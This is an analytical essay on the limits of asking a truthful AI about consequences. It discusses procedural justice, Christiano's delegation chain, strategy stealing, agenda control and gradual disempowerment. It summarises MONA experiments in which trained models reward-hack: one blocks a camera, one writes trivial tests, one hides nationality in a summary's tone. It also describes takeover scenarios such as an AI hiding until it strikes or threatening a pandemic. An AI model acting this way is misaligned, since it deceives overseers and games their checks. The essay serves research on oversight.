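People also value being heard. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990), an experimenter set students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it could change nothing, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change the target still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

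Economists call the satisfaction people get from a procedure, apart from its results, *procedural utility*. Frey and Stutzer (2005), in *Beyond Outcomes*, looked for it in Switzerland, where some cantons give citizens much more say through referendums than others. Foreign residents have the same laws and services but can't vote on them. People in cantons with stronger participation rights were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference was larger for citizens than for foreigners. This fits the idea that citizens value taking part for its own sake, although citizens and foreigners differ in many other ways, and the laws voters choose may suit voters better than foreigners.

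### The same decision from a person and from a machine

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies on choices in driving, law, medicine and war. People objected to machines making these choices, even when the decision turned out well. They objected less when the machine only advised a human who decided, which is the machine's role in the argument about truthful answers.

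An apparent preference for having a human decide may partly be a belief that humans decide better. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found that people thought a human judge fairer than an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI held a hearing and gave a decision people could interpret. It seemed to come more from a belief that a human would be more accurate and thorough than from a feeling that only a human could listen.

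Truthful answers about an AI judge's error rate could change the minds of people who reject it because they expect it to make more mistakes than a human judge, but no fact about its verdicts will persuade people who would reject it even if it made fewer. The evidence suggests that people object for both reasons, and the share of objections due to beliefs about accuracy may well shrink as people get used to systems that are more accurate than they are.

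### Writing the process into the outcome

A natural reply is that the process can be counted as part of the consequence. "300 homes lost after a vote" and "300 homes lost on an engineer's order" are then different consequences. Sen's comprehensive outcomes include the process, and Savage's consequences can too. The overseer can ask the AI how a result would come about as well as what it would be.

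Researchers studying latent knowledge already consider how an outcome came about, as in the example of the people who only look safe. In another example from Christiano and colleagues, Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris". If a tiny machine has replaced part of his brain and is producing the same answer he would have given, an honest AI must not explain that he answered because he learned it in school.

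The reply could make the premise empty, because if any difference in process can count as a difference in outcome, no choice could show that someone cares about more than outcomes. Someone who picked plan A on Monday and plan B on Tuesday could be choosing "A on a Monday" and "B on a Tuesday". In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. That rules out the days of the week and allows the vote, but it requires first judging which preferences are rational.

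Savage's theorem has a related difficulty. It derives a person's probabilities and utilities from her preferences among acts, and she must compare acts that attach any consequence to any state of the world, including acts nobody could perform. If a consequence includes "the town chose this itself", she has to rank acts in which an engineer imposes a plan on the town and the town also chose that plan itself.

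These are serious problems for a theory meant to explain or measure people's preferences. They matter less to an overseer, who knows that she wants a vote and can ask whether there will be one. But this reply makes the fifth premise safe by making the third more demanding. The third premise, that people ask about everything they would care about, now has to cover every feature of the process as well.

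### How many more questions

The town began with two plans to compare. Suppose each could follow from a vote, a council decision or an engineer's order, that families might sell willingly or under compulsion, and that the work might take one year or five. There are now

2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24

cases to judge, and ten more yes-or-no facts about the process would raise the number to 24,576.

When people care about how an outcome comes about, the value of one feature often depends on which others it is combined with. Residents then have to judge every combination, which is much harder than giving each feature one weight and adding them up. In the table at the start, a vote is worth nothing to the residents under plan A and 15 under plan B, because they object specifically to losing homes without a vote. Similarly, the value of consent, punishment and sacrifice depends heavily on what people consented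 to, what somebody did to deserve the punishment, and who made the sacrifice.

In practice, people probably care about only a few features of how a plan works. Most would want to know whether it involved force, deception or unequal treatment, and whether the people it affected had a say. An overseer could ask those questions about every plan, and they are easier to think of than unexpected side effects because they come up repeatedly. Courts have standing rules about evidence, and hospitals about consent, because those issues also recur.

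People may also have no concept for how an outcome came about, which is a harder problem. Christiano and colleagues contrast Bob's answer about Paris with a case in which Alice asks him to pick a random number and he says "7". If tiny machines in his brain had nudged him towards 7, their narrow version of the problem would let the AI attribute the answer to chance, because Alice had no explanation in mind that the machines made false. Yet Bob might care very much that something was steering him. Narrow questions can protect people from being wrong about a history they already believe in, but not their general wish to be free of influence that nobody can describe.

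### Deciding for oneself

Asking a question can even prevent a person from getting what she wanted. If someone who enjoys crosswords asks a truthful AI for the finished grid, she will get every word she was trying to find, but she will no longer be able to solve the puzzle herself.

This conflicts with a familiar result in decision theory. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), I. J. Good proved that free information can't lower the expected utility of a decision for somebody who reasons well. At worst, she can ignore it and do what she would have done anyway. But Good assumed that the information doesn't change the consequences.

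Suppose a novelist is stuck on her ending. On her own, she would find one worth 8 to her, and finding it herself would be worth another 3, for a total of 11. The AI has an ending worth 10. If it tells her, she can no longer get the extra 3 for working the ending out unaided, so she compares 10 with 8 and takes the AI's. She is worse off by 1, even though the answer was true and free.

She could instead have asked, "Would I be glad if you told me?" A truthful AI that knew her well would have answered no. So even here, part of the problem is that she has to ask the right question first, but an AI that volunteers helpful information may tell her before she thinks to ask.

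The same thing can happen to a town. If residents had planned their riverside in public meetings, they would have argued about where to put the bridge and perhaps changed their minds about what the river was for. If the AI opens the first meeting with a finished plan, the residents can still formally reject it, but the planning some of them wanted to do is already done. They might reject a good plan to get their meetings back, or accept it and feel that nobody had needed them. Describing the plan as "chosen by the residents" would be true, but it would leave out that some of them had wanted to work it out themselves.

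The town's residents could instead draw up their own plans and ask the AI only for truthful answers about what each would lead to. They would keep the part of the work they cared about and still avoid flooding the hospital. They would probably miss some plans that the AI would have found, and a town where nobody cared about the meetings would get nothing in return.

None of this weakens the modest claim much, because people who want to avoid a catastrophe rarely mind who prevents it. The exception is a world in which AI systems run everything well but people can no longer change anything, which many people would call a disaster even if everyone in it were healthy and comfortable. The overseer can ask about this in advance, since "Would people still be able to reverse this?" is about as clear as a question about murder. But people need more than the power to reverse things to get what they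 want.

### Judging the steps instead of the results

Some researchers think people should judge an AI more by how it works than by what its work leads to. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, writing for the research organisation Ought (2022), contrasted *outcome-based* systems, which developers train on final results, with *process-based* systems, which break a task into steps that people can understand and supervise.

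Ought used the James Webb Space Telescope as its model. Engineers had no earlier launches of the same telescope to learn from, but they expected it to work because they understood each part and the deployment plan. Ought thought AI could help in the same way with long-range forecasts and policy, where the results arrive too late to train on. If developers judged an AI's steps instead of its results, the AI would also have no measure of results to game. Ought admitted that developers could almost always score better on any single measure by training the whole system on it, and expected strong pressure to do so.

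The process preferences described so far have little to do with this. Ought wanted to supervise steps because it expected better and safer results. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* makes the same case. It found that a model trained to judge each step of a solution picked out correct answers more reliably than one trained only on final answers. The researchers didn't know whether this would hold outside mathematics.

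Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI at step *i* learns to maximize its total reward from then on:

*r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*_T

It may therefore do something at an early step that lets it cheat at a later one. Their method, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, removes the later terms and adds the overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be:

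*r*ᵢ + approvalᵢ

The AI can still carry out long plans, but only because each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance. It gains nothing now from a trick whose benefits come later.

The simplest of the three tests is a small grid where an AI should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The AI earns 1 per box and loses 0.01 per step. Suppose pushing in one box takes ten steps, and blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes takes thirty. Honest play earns 0.90 and cheating earns 1.70, so ordinary training favours cheating. The AI trained with the new method did not block the camera.

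In another experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Under the new method, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on tests the researchers had kept back.

The third test involves a real process preference. A model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the right decision matched nationality every time and matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that never mentioned nationality but conveyed it through the summary's tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances as sound and an otherwise identical English applicant's as worrying.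 The model trained with the new method did about as well as possible without using nationality.

A lender who looked only at results would prefer the cheating model, because its decisions were more accurate. The problem is how it reached them. A truthful AI could have revealed this, but only if the lender had asked "Would the decision change if the applicant were English?" as well as "Are these good loans?"

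The method depends on approval not being based on results. When Farquhar and colleagues approved each summary by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring its decision, the hidden signals came back. If an overseer combined the two approaches by approving steps that a truthful AI predicted would lead to a high score, the system being trained would have the same reason to cheat, unless she also asked how the system would get that score.

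The method also can't stop cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that lists the expected answers, and it leaves the AI with a reason to make a step look better to the overseer than it is. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* argues that the method also doesn't prevent an AI from forming its own long-term goals, and that it would make the AI much less capable. The post compares the AI to an employee who believes, each time she writes an email, that the world will end before she presses "send" and that her boss will then judge her on how the email looks. She might write excellent emails but still be bad at finishing a project.

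A small follow-up supports part of that worry. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) re-examined the released data for the grid, in which a neural network cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after training with ideal approval. He then replaced the ideal approval with a learned model's predictions. His best version didn't cheat either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. He trained for at most a few thousand steps, while the original work used about a million, so longer training might have closed much of the gap.

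Even with a perfect overseer, the method rules out plans whose value nobody can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol that experts thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging the move as a step would have rejected it, even though its consequences justified it. A town that only wants to stay dry gets nothing in return for losing such plans, but residents who want a plan they could have argued for themselves may not miss them.

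## Leaving the hard questions to future selves

The sixth premise is that people can judge the consequences now, or can safely postpone judgment. A resident may know exactly what process she wants the town to use and still have no idea what it should decide.

Postponing a choice can be worthwhile even if the delay causes some loss. Suppose the residents think *w*, the loss they would count for each demolished home, is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.1, and that a few years of discussion would settle it. Plan A has a total loss of 40 either way, while plan B has a loss of 33 if *w* is 0.05 and 48 if it is 0.1. If they choose today, they will pick plan A, because plan B's expected loss is 40.5. If they settle *w* first, they will pick plan B if *w* is 0.05 and plan A if it is 0.1, which lowers the expected loss to 36.5. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it adds less than 3.5 to the loss. The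 residents should put up a temporary barrier if its expense and the risk of a flood in the meantime add 2, but not if they add 6.

A few years of discussion won't settle every question. Christiano and colleagues point out that deciding whether an alien form of life is morally valuable might require concepts nobody has yet. Narrow elicitation can't supply them. They suggest having people judge only what they understand today, including whom they would trust to judge the rest.

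### One day at a time

The proposal works like this for a single overseer:

1. The AI considers many possible actions, each leading to a different future. The overseer looks at the person she would be in 24 hours in each of these futures, and asks the AI about her. Has she eaten? Is she hurt? Is she really as she appears?
2. The overseer picks the version of herself whose decisions she would trust most.
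3. The AI predicts which version of the day after that person would pick, if she could ask the same kinds of questions.
4. The AI repeats this many times.
5. It then takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

For example, the AI might be deciding whether to lock a door. If tomorrow's overseer gets fed when the door is locked and misses a meal when it isn't, today's overseer will probably pick the future where it's locked. She doesn't try to work out how locking it would affect the next century.

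The overseer would usually choose a slightly later version of herself, because she trusts people who are like her. She could choose somebody else if she were about to die or thought that person would decide more wisely. After ten years, the chain has about 3,650 links. The person at the end may have learned enough to judge things that today's overseer doesn't understand.

Only the first choice in the chain is real, and the AI has to predict all the others. Christiano and colleagues don't expect an AI to predict the opinions of people far down the chain in any detail, but they think it needs to know very little about those opinions. Whatever else future people want, they won't want to be dead or powerless. The AI can therefore keep people safe, gain influence on their behalf, and wait to use it until they have decided what they want.

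The future is also uncertain, so the overseer would be choosing among probability distributions over successors. Those successors may disagree, and somebody has to decide how to combine their opinions. The authors think this problem has a solution, but they don't give one.

### Strategy stealing

The proposal assumes that it is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI carries out complicated plans to gain influence. It also assumes that people are content for AI systems to do only the basics, by today's moral standards, until somebody works out what else to do. Finally, it assumes that the AI can reason competently about what people want and what they will say, and that the people in the chain can reason competently about their own situation.

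The AI has to gain influence because it may have rivals. If another AI with its own goals takes control of the world while people are still thinking, they will be too late to act on their conclusions. The hope that people can keep up is called *strategy stealing*, a term from game theory. In games where both players have the same moves available and an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method herself.

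*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies a looser version to the long-run future. It assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence that future, a similarly sized group of people has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much *flexible influence*, meaning influence they could use for many purposes. They don't have to spy on the rival, because their own AI can search for good plans just as well. If people hold 99% of the world's resources and the unaligned AI holds 1%, they could split into 99 groups, each as strong as the AI, and would expect to keep about 99% of the influence while they decided what to do with it.

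A small handicap would do little harm. Suppose the unaligned AI's resources grow by 10% a year and people's grow by 8%, because people spend something on staying safe. After a century people would still hold about 94% of the total, and the AI would take about 250 years to catch up. The assumption is much less likely to hold if the AI can attack. An AI doesn't need food or air, so it could threaten people with a pandemic that wouldn't harm it. It could also hide until it was ready to strike, and people who copied the strategy after the first strike would be too late.

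In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai raised a different objection, that an AI that respects its user's short-term wishes will also respect her mistakes, and so may lose to an AI that plans far ahead without consulting anybody. Christiano replied that he meant broad wishes, such as wanting to gain influence and stay in control of it. He also meant what the user would want on reflection, which may differ from what she would say if asked. Wei Dai thought Christiano was using a narrow idea of short-term wishes to argue that the AI would be safe, and a much broader one to argue that it would be competitive.

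That complaint seems fair. An overseer can ask whether she would still control the money an AI made for her, and that question has a factual answer. What she would want on reflection also depends on her values.

### The paperclip advertisement

The overseer can use narrow questions to learn whether tomorrow's version of herself has eaten, but not whether something has quietly changed what she will come to value. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement chosen by a skilled marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. Five years after watching it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. She never notices anything wrong. If the AI acts on her eventual opinion, it will help fill the world with paperclips, and it has no reason to warn her about the advertisement.

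Before she watches it, she could ask where she will be in five years and object to the answer. That works for paperclips because the result is absurd. A real future might contain new technologies and ideologies, and she might not be able to tell whether its people had grown wiser or been manipulated. How happy they seemed would be an unreliable guide, because manipulation can make people happy too.

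The proposed remedy relies on this kind of manipulation being rare. The overseer might have watched any of ten advertisements, and today she doesn't care which. Suppose each of the ten resulting versions of her rates two futures from 0 to 100:

| | Each of the nine other versions | The version who saw the paperclip advertisement | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary future | 60 | 5 | 54.5 |
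| Paperclip future | 2 | 100 | 11.8 |

An AI that listened only to the manipulated version would make paperclips. Going by the average instead would avoid this without anyone having to find out how the advertisement worked.

This result depends on ratings being capped at 100 and on manipulation being rare. If the manipulated version could give the paperclip future a rating of 10,000, that future's average would be about 1,002 and it would win. If six of the ten advertisements promoted paperclips equally well, the paperclip future would average 60.8 and the ordinary one 27. This could easily happen if several companies or AIs were all pushing people in the same direction.

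Averaging also cancels good influences. Suppose that in one of the ten futures, a friend persuades the overseer that she has been treating her brother unfairly. The other nine versions never hear the argument, and they outvote the one who did. The overseer can prevent this by saying in advance that she wants to hear from her friend, because she then no longer considers the ten versions equally good. But she has to know beforehand who will help her think and who will manipulate her, and she can't learn that from averaging.

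### When the average is wrong

To calculate the average, the AI has to say what the overseer would have believed if she had seen a different advertisement. This is fairly easy if the AI is choosing the advertisement itself, since it has to compare the options anyway. It is much harder if somebody else is choosing, because the AI may know that a rival marketer exists without being able to list the advertisements the marketer considered. If there are two marketers and the AI varies only the choice of one, the other may succeed every time, so every version of the overseer ends up loving paperclips and the average looks perfectly consistent. Christiano and colleagues hope that an AI clever enough to foresee what a rival will do can also estimate what would have happened otherwise. They think it fairly plausible that this will remain an open problem even after researchers learn to get honest answers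 to narrow questions.

A second problem arises even when nobody is manipulating people. Suppose people can think clearly only in roughly the air they are used to, and small changes to it drive them mad too slowly for an observer to notice. If the AI compares ten possible atmospheres and people stay sane in only one, the average mostly reflects the opinions of people who have gone mad. The method can't distinguish an unusual condition that people need to think well from one that somebody arranged to mislead them.

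The authors would start by trusting the average, but let the AI overrule it when one situation is much closer to the conditions in which people have always lived. They warn against simply trusting what would have happened by default, because that may include other people's attempts at manipulation. Keeping people in familiar conditions is a sensible rule for air, but it is harder to apply to conversation because the proposal depends on people having an AI adviser, which is itself unfamiliar.

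The third difficulty is deciding who should judge. It might be much easier for the AI to make future people delighted with very little than to gain influence they could use. If the last person in the chain rated the world she lived in, the AI could do well by making her easy to please. To remove this incentive, the proposal is for a person in one possible future to judge a different one. She would ask the AI about it, just as today's overseer asks about tomorrow.

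But this judge may not share the tastes of anyone in the world she is judging. She may also have a stake in the result. Suppose she learns that the AI made a serious mistake years before she was born. If she reports it, the AI will choose a different past, and she will never exist. She might reasonably keep quiet, and the AI would never find out that it should have acted differently.

### Asking about a very long reflection

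A rival approach skips the chain and asks what the overseer would choose after thinking for a very long time. The approach is appealing because people already ask themselves what they would think if they understood a situation better, as *On the limits of idealized values* observes. Christiano turned the idea into a design in Arbital's *Safe AI from question-answering*. The design needs only a machine that answers yes-or-no questions at least as well as a person would guess. Before each decision, the AI asks which option the user would think best after considering the situation at great length, and takes the more probable answer. The imagined reflection could include simulating a civilization or developing new branches of science.

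He proves that nobody can get a better result, as judged by the user after this reflection, without a better question-answerer. Let A be the AI just described and B any other AI, and let *U*ₖ be the expected result if B makes the first *k* decisions and A makes the rest. With *n* decisions in all,

*U*ₙ − *U*₀ = (*U*₁ − *U*₀) + (*U*₂ − *U*₁) + … + (*U*ₙ − *U*ₙ₋₁)

because the terms in the middle cancel, which mathematicians call a *telescoping sum*. Each bracket is the gain from letting B make one more decision. For simplicity, the proof assumes that the reflecting user picks an answer at random, with the odds set so that this gain equals B's chance of being right minus A's. If the results run 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, the three gains are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.2, so B is more likely than A to be right by an average of 0.1 per question. If B gets a better result overall, it must therefore be the better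 question-answerer.

The theorem depends entirely on the quality of the reflection, and Christiano admits that nobody can run the reflection to test it. The imagined user's surroundings would be so unlike ordinary life that she might decide she was in a simulation and start behaving erratically. Developers also couldn't train the AI on examples of correct answers, because nobody has any. Christiano found these problems troubling but not fatal, and expected that a failed system would probably just not work. The chain of delegates handles these problems better because it passes through people leading fairly normal lives, and the overseer can check tomorrow whether the AI correctly predicted what she would say. However, the AI acts on the last link in the chain, which she can't check in advance.

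### Errors that build up

Each person in the chain has to pick a good successor, and small mistakes could add up. Suppose that on any given day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking somebody whose judgment has gone wrong. If nobody ever puts such a mistake right, the chance that the chain is still sound after 50 years is

0.9999¹⁸²⁵⁰ ≈ 16%

The chain is much more reliable if people can recover from their errors. If somebody whose judgment has gone wrong has a 1 in 100 chance each day of noticing and correcting it, the chain will be wrong only about 1% of the time, however long it runs. The errors to worry about are therefore the ones that also remove the wish to correct them, as the paperclip advertisement did.

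Christiano and colleagues reply that everybody already runs this risk. People make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and they trust that future self to do the same. With an AI protecting them, they could be just as cautious as before. If future people still can't work out what is good after many generations and with better tools, Christiano and colleagues see little hope that anybody could.

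This is a good answer to anyone who wants a guarantee, since ordinary life doesn't offer one either. It is less convincing as a reason to expect the same level of risk as in ordinary life, because nobody has yet had to stay level-headed for decades among AIs that argue better than people do. Delegates who form their preferences only when asked may also choose different successors depending on how the AI words the question.

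### Plans that erase their starting point

A chain could also go wrong without anybody making a mistake they would recognise. Some researchers compare changing values to water running downhill. Many rivers reach the Atlantic, and a drop in the middle of the ocean carries almost no trace of where it started. Similarly, a plan to learn more and then decide might leave very different people with the same values, because the process erases whatever they began with. If people choose among such plans by how appealing they sound, they may well choose one that does this.

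Suppose a thousand people, each with different values, go through the chain. Identifying one of them takes about ten bits of information. If all thousand end with the same verdict, it contains none of those bits, and it is hard to see in what sense it is what any particular one of them wanted. Averaging over ten versions of an overseer wouldn't reveal the problem, because all ten would drift to the same verdict.

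But people also converge when they discover the truth. Pupils might make different guesses at 17 × 23, and nobody minds that they all end up at 391. Whether agreement about values is like this depends on whether there are moral truths to discover, which philosophers dispute. A truthful AI could at least tell the overseer whether someone with the opposite values would reach the same verdict. She might then reject the plan because she wants her own values to survive, or accept it because she thinks everyone would be learning the truth. She has to make that choice at the start, even though it is itself one of the hard questions.

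### Whether people can afford to wait

The second assumption was that people would be content to wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates what waiting costs people who are alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, which comes to about 620 million over ten years, and AI far more capable than people might prevent many of those deaths. Suppose it would raise the average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, but launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everybody at once. Launching it increases life expectancy if

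(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

This compares launching now with never launching. Waiting can be better if safety research reduces the risk over time, but in most of the cases Bostrom considers, the best delay is less than ten years. A long wait isn't worthwhile when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls anyway, or when it is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk. For many of these cases he suggests developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He leaves out the interests of people who might live in the future and notes that counting them could justify much longer delays.

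The delegation proposal avoids much of this loss because it postpones judgments about the far future but not the use of AI. A sick person doesn't need a theory of what makes alien life valuable before taking a cure, and curing disease presumably counts as one of the basics. So people could wait a long time if their AI systems could protect them and keep up with every rival. If not, they would have to slow AI down to gain time.

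In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for an international agreement and a slowdown that the United States and China could verify. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, wants the transition to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. An overseer who reviews her situation once a day would then have about 3,650 chances to notice a problem instead of 365. But Axios lists a gridlocked Congress and tension with China among the obstacles, and Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, said it was worth recommending the right policy even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. By November, the group expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, in 2027.

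Even the slow version would be fast by ordinary standards. In the group's scenario, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, so people would have to decide within a few years how to support everyone else. They couldn't leave that question to the last person in the chain.

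## From knowing the consequences to getting the preferred one

Once the residents of the river town know what they want, they still have to get it built. The seventh premise is that people can put their choice into effect. This premise can fail even if they know every consequence of every plan on the ballot, because someone else may decide which plans reach the ballot, when the vote happens and who can vote.

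### A levee twice as high as the mayor wanted

*Proposal power* is control over which options reach the person who chooses. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies it in local referendums on public spending. Only officials can propose a budget, and they want to spend as much as possible. Voters can accept the proposal or fall back on the status quo.

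Suppose the town has no levee. The mayor wants one 5 metres high and minds each metre above or below that equally. The AI drawing up the plans prefers 12 metres. It offers her one plan, answers all her questions truthfully, and lets her accept or refuse.

The mayor wants a 5-metre levee, so a 10-metre levee is as far from what she wants as no levee at all. She will accept anything up to 10 metres, assuming, as Romer and Rosenthal do, that she says yes when she is indifferent. The AI therefore offers 10. The mayor knows exactly what she is getting, but she ends up no better off than if she had done nothing.

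If the existing levee is *q* metres high and she wants *c* metres, the highest levee she will accept is 2*c* − *q*.

| Existing levee | Highest levee she accepts | Distance from what she wants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 10 m | 5 m |
| 2 m | 8 m | 3 m |
| 4 m | 6 m | 1 m |

The worse off the mayor would be after refusing, the more the AI can get. Romer and Rosenthal conclude from this that voters may do better if officials can spend some money without voters' approval. If the AI could build 4 metres whatever the mayor said, she could safely turn down 10 and would accept at most 6. Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the model on school districts in Oregon, which needed voters' approval to spend more than a limit based on their 1916 spending. Among otherwise similar districts, the model predicts that voters would approve larger budgets where this limit was lower.

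The mayor's veto still protects her from anything worse than having no levee, so the modest claim holds if having no levee is tolerable. The strong claim fails because she wanted a 5-metre levee and got a 10-metre one.

In *The Setter Model* (2012), Rosenthal wrote that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. Real voters can often demand a second offer, and real officials don't know exactly what voters will accept. An AI that predicts people well might fit the model more closely than any official does.

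### Getting a better offer

The mayor could invite other proposals. Suppose a second AI would like a levee of 2 metres. If it offers 2, the first AI has to offer less than 8 to win. The second then has to offer a little more than 2, and their offers move towards 5. But if the second AI would like 9 metres, it can offer 9 and win, and the first has no reason to go lower. The mayor is then only a metre better off. Competition works well here if the proposers want heights on opposite sides of the one she prefers, but it also requires rivals who can draw up a serious plan. Romer and Rosenthal call the obstacles to this "barriers to entry".

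She could also ask the AI whether there is a plan she would like better than the 10-metre levee. A truthful AI that knew what she wanted would have to say yes, and she could then ask to see the plan. But if the AI had examined only levees of 10 metres or more, it could truthfully answer "none that I know of". She would also have to ask how it searched, and perhaps make it search again.

A better remedy may be to replace proposals from anyone with a preference with a search that ranks the plans by the mayor's own judgment, as in the vault that Christiano and colleagues describe. If the search tried every height from 0 to 12 metres in half-metre steps, it would consider 25 levees and put the 5-metre one first, without anyone having to think of that plan or ask for it.

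This requires a good model of the mayor's judgment and a search that includes the plan she wants. Christiano and colleagues have people choose among the possible worlds that the AI is considering, so the mayor can't choose one that it never considers. If the software suggests only high levees, even an accurate ranking can only put the least bad of them first.

### Three voters and a deadline

A veto can protect one person without protecting a group. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a chair who can propose several changes in a row, choosing each one after seeing the result of the last vote. The voters know what everybody wants and look ahead.

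In their example there are four options, and Z is what happens if nobody changes anything. Suppose an AI is the chair and likes W best, then X, then Y, then Z. Three residents vote by majority, with these preferences:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Z | W | X | Y |
| Ben | X | Y | Z | W |
| Cara | Y | Z | W | X |

All three prefer Z to W, but the AI can get W in three rounds by proposing Y, then X, then W. Ana knows that if Y passes in the first round, the final result will be W, and that if Y fails, the AI can still get X in the two remaining rounds. She and Cara both prefer W to X, so they vote for Y, even though Ana likes Y least. In each of the next two rounds, they again have to choose between ending with W and ending with X, and they choose W. Nobody misled them or made a mistake, but all three would have preferred not to have the meeting at all.

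According to Ali and colleagues, a chair with enough rounds always gets her favourite outcome if, for every other outcome, there is some alternative that both she and a majority prefer. In standard models, this condition almost always holds when the options differ in at least three ways, such as a levee's height, route and cost. It also holds when the chair can add side payments.

However, the number of rounds has to be limited. Earlier research found that a chair has much less power if the group can keep reopening the question, so she benefits from inventing a reason to stop on a fixed date. Residents therefore have reason to be suspicious of an AI that calls for a decision by Friday. They can ask it what would go wrong if they waited until Monday.

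The theory assumes unusually far-sighted voters, but some evidence suggests that agendas also influence real ones. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that, in some circumstances, a person can control a group's decision by controlling only its agenda.

This trick can't produce a disaster that every voter ranks last, because W has to beat another option by majority vote in the final round, and such a disaster would lose. The modest claim therefore still holds, but the strong claim can fail for every voter at once.

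### Whose preferences count

A group can have trouble choosing a plan even when no proposer is pushing its own agenda. Suppose 600 residents live on the hill and 400 by the river. Compared with plan A, plan B saves each hill resident 1 and costs each riverside resident 5. Plan B wins a vote by 600 to 400. But it saves the hill residents 600 in total and costs the riverside residents 2,000, so plan A wins if the town compares total losses. An AI can report all these numbers and predict the vote, but that information doesn't determine whether the town should follow the majority, minimize total losses or protect the people who would lose most.

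Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that their proposal for delegating to future selves applies almost unchanged to a firm, a neighbourhood or any other group that uses an AI. That seems right, but the group's existing way of making decisions would carry over, including any unfairness in it.

When people choose separately, they can also get a result that none of them wants. Suppose East and West are towns on opposite banks of a river. A higher levee protects the town that builds it and pushes water towards the other. The table gives each town's loss.

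| | West keeps its levee low | West raises its levee |
|---|---|---|
| East keeps its levee low | East 10, West 10 | East 20, West 5 |
| East raises its levee | East 5, West 20 | East 15, West 15 |

Each town asks its own AI what to expect. Both AIs truthfully report that raising the levee will reduce their town's loss by 5, whatever the other town does. Both towns raise their levees, and each loses 15 instead of the 10 it would have lost if neither had.

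If the towns asked their AIs how to get the lower loss, the AIs could suggest a treaty with a fine of more than 5 for raising a levee, provided that some court could collect it. If the towns face the same choice every year, they may not need a court. Each could promise to keep its levee low until the other raises one, and then to raise its own for good. Cheating would reduce a town's loss by 5 this year and increase it by 5 in every later year. The town would be no better off if a loss next year counts at least half as much as the same loss now. But each town has to be able to see what the other has done, and the first-year gain from cheating must be small enough for the threat of retaliation to deter it.

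Climate policy shows that people can have good forecasts and still not get the outcome they want. In 2015, governments agreed in Paris to keep global warming well below 2°C. In November 2025, the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that their current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century. At the UN climate conference in Brazil later that month, more than 80 countries supported drawing up a roadmap away from fossil fuels. But the conference decides by consensus, and its final agreement did not mention fossil fuels.

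The delegates had plenty of information about the consequences. Some governments presumably got what they wanted, since they preferred to keep selling oil. Others didn't want to cut emissions unless their rivals did too. A truthful AI might have found a deal that more of them would accept, but a more accurate temperature forecast probably wouldn't have changed the result.

### Losing influence without a takeover

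*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that competition could cause people to lose most of their influence over the world even if no AI tries to seize power.

Economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to work, think and fight for them. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy and about 60% of national income goes to labour, so companies have to please people and employ them. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and fairly content.

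If AI does the work more cheaply, this dependence disappears. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose to companies that let AI decide. The winning companies then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to regain what they have lost. A state funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of what happens, and a more extreme one, in which people can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems make more profitable use of the same resources. The authors say that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent these outcomes, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping them.

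The levee game has the same structure. If one company tells its AI to make the company as powerful as possible, and a competitor adds the condition that people must stay in charge, the first company has more options and will probably win. This can happen even if both AIs answer every question truthfully, including "Will this leave our own managers with less to decide?"

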